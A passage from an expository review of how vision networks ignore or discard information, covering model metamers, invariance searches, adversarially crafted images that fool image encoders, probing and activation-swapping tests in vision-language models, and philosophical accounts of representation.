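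f(x′) = f(x) but o(x′) ≠ o(x)

Perfect accuracy does not show that a network represents the property that separates the classes. In one experiment, a network learned to sort points in a 100-dimensional space by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It made no errors, yet the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

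A classifier would have this weakness if it used only half of the coordinates, for example by adding up the squares of the first 50. This sum is about 0.5 for a random point on the inner sphere and about 50 for one on the outer sphere, so a cut-off of 10 separates them almost perfectly. But someone could move an inner point to the outer sphere by changing only the other 50 coordinates, and the sum would stay at about 0.5.

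Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that loses no information, so that they could run it backwards. Its output has as many numbers as the input image, but it classifies the image using only 1,000 of them, which are scores for the ImageNet categories. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of the standard ResNet-18. A gradual search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, although the scores matched only approximately.

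Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards scores that predict the label. Once a few features predict it well, training gives little reward for using the others. To address this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This moves information about the label into the scores.

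Training a model to be stable can make it less responsive to changes in an image's true category. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true category but not the classifier's answer. Such training rewards a model for giving the same answer for every image within a set distance of a training image, so it rewards a wrong answer if a change of that size can turn one handwritten digit into another.

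### Images that match inside a network

In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage, then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations at that stage nearly matched. Later stages in these networks receive only what earlier ones pass on, so when the activations match at one stage, the final answer matches too.

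People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. For the final stages, their accuracy fell almost to chance, while the networks still classified the metamers as intended. Many of these images looked like noise. The pattern held for all ten standard classifiers tested and for four networks trained without labels.

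Reducing the networks' reliance on texture did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, did, but metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Jacobsen's result, which seems to conflict with this, came from searching near a given image for a change that alters its category. Feather and colleagues instead started from noise and did not try to make the metamer look like anything else. A network could therefore produce more recognisable metamers on average and still have worse failures close to particular images.

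A network's resistance to adversarial examples was also a poor predictor of how easily people recognised its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which could be due to chance. Two modified versions of the network AlexNet were about equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across models and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely those that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are specific to one network and are not needed for the task.

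A network that merely copied its input would pass the test, because all its metamers would look like the original. A unit that fails the test because it responds to noise could still detect dogs reliably in photographs, but its label would then hold for a narrower range of images than "dog detector" suggests.

### Later searches for false matches

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes metamers that match several networks at once. Combining networks made the images easier to recognise, as expected if each network's own invariances cancel out. The exception was adversarially trained vision transformers, whose joint metamers could look natural and still be hard to recognise. A natural appearance is therefore not enough to show that the content has survived.

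Metamers match responses across a whole stage, but a similar search can show which image changes barely affect a single unit. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that kept the response of a ResNet-50 category unit close to its level for a reference image while changing an earlier stage as much as possible. The images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast when the search maximised change in the pixels, in texture when it used a middle layer, and in the object's pose when it used a late layer. Ideally, a unit that recognises objects would respond similarly across poses.

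People found the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 easier to recognise than those from a standard one, but this advantage shrank when the search changed deeper layers. For the adversarially trained network, the images made by changing pixels lowered the unit's activation by 34% on average, so "invariant" here means only that the unit still responds strongly.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured the limits of people's perception more directly than these methods, which start with a network and then ask what people see. They altered a picture along directions taken from the layers of a network, and adjusted the size of the change after each answer until people could only just detect it. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones, which the researchers take as a sign of weaker agreement at the early stages. Feather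 and colleagues found the largest disagreement at the late stages, but they looked for differences that people see and the network discards, while Kamao and colleagues found differences that change the network's features but that people miss. Kamao and colleagues also used only one network.

Current encoders also give false matches. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a white image and changed one colour value of one pixel at a time, keeping only changes that brought the encoder's activations closer to a chosen target. For OpenCLIP, the target was the activation for a phrase such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". For DINOv3, it was the average activation for photographs of a category. After 50,000 attempted changes, the images still looked like white squares with a few coloured dots.

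| | OpenCLIP | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to target, blank image | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Similarity to target, dotted image | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Similarity to target, real photographs | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Target ranked first among 1,000 | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| Colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.61% |

On average, the dots matched OpenCLIP's phrases better than real photographs did. Blending a dotted image with a photograph of the target often gave a lower similarity than either image alone, which suggests that the dots do not act as a faint version of the object. Dots made for one encoder had little effect on the other. The result is a strong reason not to treat similarity as proof of content when someone may have tampered with the image, but it gives little information about how often ordinary photographs cause such errors.

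Researchers can also look for false matches among existing images. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a test of 135 image pairs that are close in CLIP's activations but far apart in DINOv2's, including pairs that differ in an object's orientation or number. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions, so a model with identical activations for both images would score zero. According to *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), a base-sized CLIP scored 12.59%, or 17 pairs. Training it to organise images more as DINOv2 does raised the score to 15.56%, only four more pairs. Because the pairs were chosen to be hard for CLIP, the low score shows that false matches occur but not how common they are.

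### Information that is present but unused

A model's activations can also contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, a and b, and the rest of the network computes only 2a. If b is the distance to a wall, a linear probe can read the distance perfectly, yet setting b to zero leaves the output unchanged. To test whether the model uses the distance, researchers have to change b, run the later layers and check whether the output changes.

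The information may lie along several directions, which together span a subspace. If the columns of V are directions at right angles to one another, each of length one, a researcher can remove the subspace from the activations h with

h′ = h − VVᵀh

and can keep only the subspace with VVᵀh. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, applied both operations to three encoders trained without labels: DINOv2, iBOT and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. They trained linear probes to estimate depth in photographs of rooms, using activations from four layers together. The score was the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

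They then ranked the directions in each probe's weights by how strongly the probe relied on them, and edited the activations without retraining the probe. Removing the top directions brought the score below 0.18, compared with 0.92 for the intact activations of DINOv2. Keeping only the top directions hardly changed the score, but keeping only an equal number of random directions was as damaging as removing the top ones. In MAE, 32 of 4,096 directions were enough to keep over 98% of the probe's original score, while DINOv2 needed 64 or more. Probes trained from different random starts mostly agreed on the top 16 directions but not on the lower-ranked ones.

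The depth information that these probes read lies in a small subspace. It is less clear whether other directions also contain depth information, because the researchers did not retrain the probe after removing directions. Suppose two directions both encode the distance s, so that the representation is h = (s, s), and the probe reads only the first. Removing the first direction would reduce the probe's output to zero, but a new probe could still read s from the second. Retraining the probe after each removal would test for such copies.

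A low linear-probe score is also ambiguous. MAE scored 0.60 with a linear probe but 0.70 with a decoder that could combine patches, so some of its depth information was present in a form the linear probe could not extract.

Zhou and colleagues did not run the edited activations through the encoder's later layers, so their results show which information the probe uses but not whether the encoder uses it. In DINOv2, surface orientation was easiest to read at layer 18, depth at layer 21 and object type at layer 24, the last layer. The encoder might use the earlier geometric information to compute object type, or that information might fade without being used. One could test this by removing the depth directions at layer 18 and measuring the change in object recognition at layer 24, with random directions removed as a control.

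### Swapping activations to test for use

Tests of vision-language models come closer to this. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones, although a probe could often read the true count from the model's middle layers.

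The researchers ran the model on the ordinary picture, but at one layer they replaced the activations of the prompt's last token with those from the edited picture. They measured how far this shifted the model's scores towards the new count. Swapping at the end of the network, which transfers the edit's whole effect on the answer, gave a shift of 0.301. Swapping the input to layer 27 gave only 0.067, while swapping just after that layer's attention step gave 0.227. Most of the effect therefore reached the last token in that attention step, long after the count had become readable at that token.

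The model may still use the count in the middle layers, even though the swap had only a small effect there. The swap changed only one token, and later attention could restore the old count from image tokens that still came from the ordinary picture.

The result of such a test can depend on which tokens are swapped. In one experiment from *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the answer depended on the order of coloured squares. Swapping the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping whole strips of the image, including the background, did. An experiment limited to the squares would have suggested that the model did not use the order information from the vision encoder.

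Probes need their own controls. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. Some probes reached near-perfect accuracy by detecting whatever colour was in a patch, without identifying the shape in question. The researchers stopped this by adding diagrams in which that shape was missing. The improved probes could read an arrow's direction from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations, although the model's own answers were right only 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Corrupting the activations that the probes read best made the model's answers worse for some properties, so the model uses some of the information that probes find.

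*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports a more negative result for three models on questions with two possible answers. The models' middle layers contained correct answers that the models did not give, but transferring those layers' activations did not reliably change their answers. The paper does not rule out that a more precise intervention could change them.

### What philosophers require of a representation

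In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Fred Dretske argued that a state represents a property if it has the function of indicating that property. A car's speedometer works by measuring how fast an axle turns, but its function is to indicate speed. If the car gets smaller wheels, the speedometer still tracks the axle perfectly but misrepresents the speed. So a state does not necessarily represent the property it correlates with most reliably. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske held that an internal state can gain such a function through learning, if it starts to control behaviour because of what it indicates. On that view, depth information that a model never used would not yet represent depth for the model.

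Morimoto and colleagues trained their one-filter gloss network to predict human judgements, so on Dretske's account its output has the function of indicating how glossy people will find a surface. If a small lamp makes a surface look glossier to people and also raises the output, the higher output is not an error. It would be an error if training on true reflectance had produced the same filter.

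The account is harder to apply to units inside a network because nobody gives them a target of their own. If every dog in the training images has fur, the training history may not determine whether a unit's function is to indicate dogs or fur.

Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception requires more than a useful correlation and begins with perceptual constancy. A bacterium can respond to light in a way that helps it survive, but Burge counts this as registering a stimulus, not perceiving an object. He also objected to basing accuracy on biological function, because evolution selects for survival, and a false alarm can help an animal survive.

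The two colour networks of Flachot and colleagues each have an output that names an object's paint. DeepCC, which was trained under many lights, passes Burge's test across those lights because it names the same paint when the light changes and a different one when the paint changes. Deep65, which was trained under one light, responds only to the colour that reaches the camera. DeepCC makes errors when the room and the object have different lights, but these do not disqualify it, since human constancy also fails in misleading scenes. However, Burge was writing about perception by whole animals, so passing his test would not by itself mean that a classifier perceives.

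In *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996), Kathleen Akins questioned whether the function of the senses is to report fixed properties. Her main example is the sense of temperature. The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold. Their numbers differ from one part of the body to another, and their responses depend on the skin's starting temperature and how fast it changes, so the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. These receptors are poor at measuring temperature but good at warning an animal about what heat or cold may do to its body. Akins called such sensory systems narcissistic because their signals concern what a stimulus means for the animal.

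The "Elsewhere" feature that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 suits this view. It fires on the area around an object and stops when someone masks the object, so its activation on an unchanged patch of grass can be high or low. Following Akins, one would ask how the signal helps the system with its task, rather than look for a property of grass that the feature detects. A critic could reply that the feature tracks a fixed property, namely lying outside an object in view. That label may well be accurate, but it describes the patch's relation to the rest of the scene, and finding it required considering what the feature is useful for.

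### Neurons that depend on context

Even in the eye, some neurons have no fixed preference. Ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the brain, and textbooks divide many of them into ON cells, which respond when light increases, and OFF cells, which respond when it decreases. Goldin and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, added faint random patterns to natural images and found that a single cell could signal an increase in light in one image and a decrease in another. The cells still encoded contrast reliably, so a cell or unit whose preference seems to change may only be mislabelled. One InceptionV1 unit, for example, looked like a faulty curve detector until researchers relabelled it as a detector of tilted circles.

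In the visual cortex of macaques, many neurons fire steadily even when the animal looks at a blank grey screen. One visual feature raises such a neuron's firing rate above this baseline and another lowers it, often with no obvious relation between the two. A label that names only the first feature omits the one that lowers the rate, and a rate near the baseline may mean that both features are present or that neither is. Other neurons respond to a narrow range of images and otherwise stay almost silent, much like classical feature detectors, and there is a continuous range between the two types. Much of this evidence comes from networks trained to predict the neurons' responses, although recordings from the animals support the main pattern. A neuron of the first type may still have a fixed meaning if its firing rate consistently reflects the balance between its two features.
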